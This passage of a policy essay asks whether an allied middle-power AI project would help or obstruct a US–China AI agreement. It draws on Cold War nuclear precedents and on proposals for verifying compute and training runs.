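In 1966 the American and Soviet governments owned all the weapons they were negotiating over. Private companies own most frontier AI models, and they make deals across borders without waiting for a treaty. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) reports on one such deal, between Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany. A merger can put model weights under foreign ownership even if no one transfers the files.

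Governments have controlled private industry to carry out treaties before. Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the ban on chemical weapons, and the order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours. Control is harder when a company in one country employs an engineer in a second to run chips in a third. MIRI's draft makes all three governments responsible, which is sensible in principle, but in an allied project each could expect another to do the checking.

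Verification would be harder too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty never gave Soviet inspectors access to American bunkers in Germany, and Moscow relied on its own intelligence to learn whether the warheads had stayed in American hands. But someone can send a model's weights over a cable, leaving nothing for a satellite to photograph. Large data centres are easier to watch. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Finding a site does not reveal what its chips are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that reliable monitoring devices built into chips are two to five years away, and until then inspectors would have to be on site.

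A project spread over several countries would need more inspectors and the consent of more governments. Belfield lists harder monitoring as a drawback of that design and would rather put the main computing sites in the United States.

### How a joint project could help

Belfield nevertheless argues that an allied project would make an agreement with China easier to reach. His most convincing reason is that the partners would have to share information. Before a large training run, they would need to know its start date, length, computing power and data, and they would want to see risk assessments and test results. The project could give Beijing an edited version of this information, and a secret run would be harder to hide from several governments than from one. Belfield adds that Chinese leaders would worry less about a surprise attack using AI if an American president first had to persuade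 a dozen allies and companies to take part.

A joint project might also leave fewer programmes to control. Goldman names Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries trying to build their own AI systems. If all seven succeeded, an agreement would have to cover nine national efforts, including the American and Chinese ones. In Belfield's plan, the joint project would gradually absorb its rivals by getting the best chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them. Inspectors could then concentrate on a few very large sites.

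American officials made much the same case for the MLF, and Khrushchev's successors insisted on a ban anyway. A further difficulty is that Belfield wants the project both to reassure China and to secure "a clear lead" over it. He thinks a secure lead would let the allies take more care over safety. That may be true, but a government that is falling further behind is unlikely to be much reassured by its rival's extra care. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened.

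Whether an allied project would obstruct an agreement could depend largely on the order of events. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last, so the allies would ask China to sign after its position had worsened. If the allies instead offered inspection from the start and accepted a limit on the size of their training runs, Beijing would get something in return for tolerating the project. This approach would be closer to the British plan of 1964, which tried to write safeguards into the nuclear force's charter. Moscow rejected that plan because West Germany would still have been a member. China might not have a similar objection to a project that excluded Japan and Taiwan.

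Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for research proposals, suggests that some middle powers could also help as neutral parties who check whether others are keeping an agreement. China would have little reason to accept an inspector from a country with a stake in a competing frontier model, so governments may have to choose between the two roles. Forethought advises middle powers against building their own frontier AI, mainly because they would struggle to catch up. It recommends that they use their position in the chip supply chain to secure access and, if the United States seemed close to total dominance, to demand a slowdown.

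### A project that excludes both powers

Washington and Beijing might also agree to oppose a project that belonged to neither. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman set out a theory of how this happened with nuclear weapons in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Some scholars see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly, and others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had to be both. A few states would have built the bomb unless the superpowers stopped them, and stopping them was practical only because most others complied by choice.

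The superpowers had to act together because they needed to share the burden and neither wanted to restrain its own allies while the other armed its allies. In this account, they became willing to do so after seeing how nuclear weapons strained alliances. France grew more defiant inside NATO after its first test, and China had broken with Moscow. Nuti doubts that these quarrels were decisive. He gives more weight to West Germany and to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which exposed American cities to attack and made Washington more interested in stability than in sharing weapons.

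The theory gives only weak grounds for expecting the United States and China to collude over AI at present. No ally of either power has yet used a frontier model to defy it. A project that excluded the United States would also divide the American camp, and China might welcome that, much as Gomulka wanted Moscow to encourage quarrels within NATO. Forethought even advises middle powers to build relations with China, so they can credibly threaten to send it their chips and chip-making equipment if Washington denies them access. Coe and Vaynman built their model for two superpowers in the Cold War, and in her review for *Article Review Forum 68*, Julia Macdonald notes that they leave open whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is now eroding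 even nuclear cooperation.

The two powers' incentives would change once they had accepted limits of their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. Both governments would then be giving up profits and military advantages while a third party overtook them. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides for sanctions against such a project and, as a last resort, action to disrupt it. An allied project without the United States may therefore do little to prevent an agreement, but may become the first target of these measures.

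How likely an allied AI project is to obstruct a US–China agreement depends on how close the project gets to the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across all the layers of AI, from chips to applications. The two superpowers would not need to collude against an allied model well behind their own, unless the agreement's cap had frozen their models and given the allied one time to catch up.

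The allies' willingness to comply would matter as much as the pressure on them. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out that its agreement would block dangerous AI for everyone, including the superpowers, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. That is a fairer bargain, though the United States and China would still hold the vetoes and the strongest existing models. Most proposals for an allied project start from the fear of being cut off, so the two powers would probably have to offer the allies dependable access to those models in exchange for giving up the project. If the agreement also contained the adapted Article I, however, the supplier would always be able to withdraw that access.
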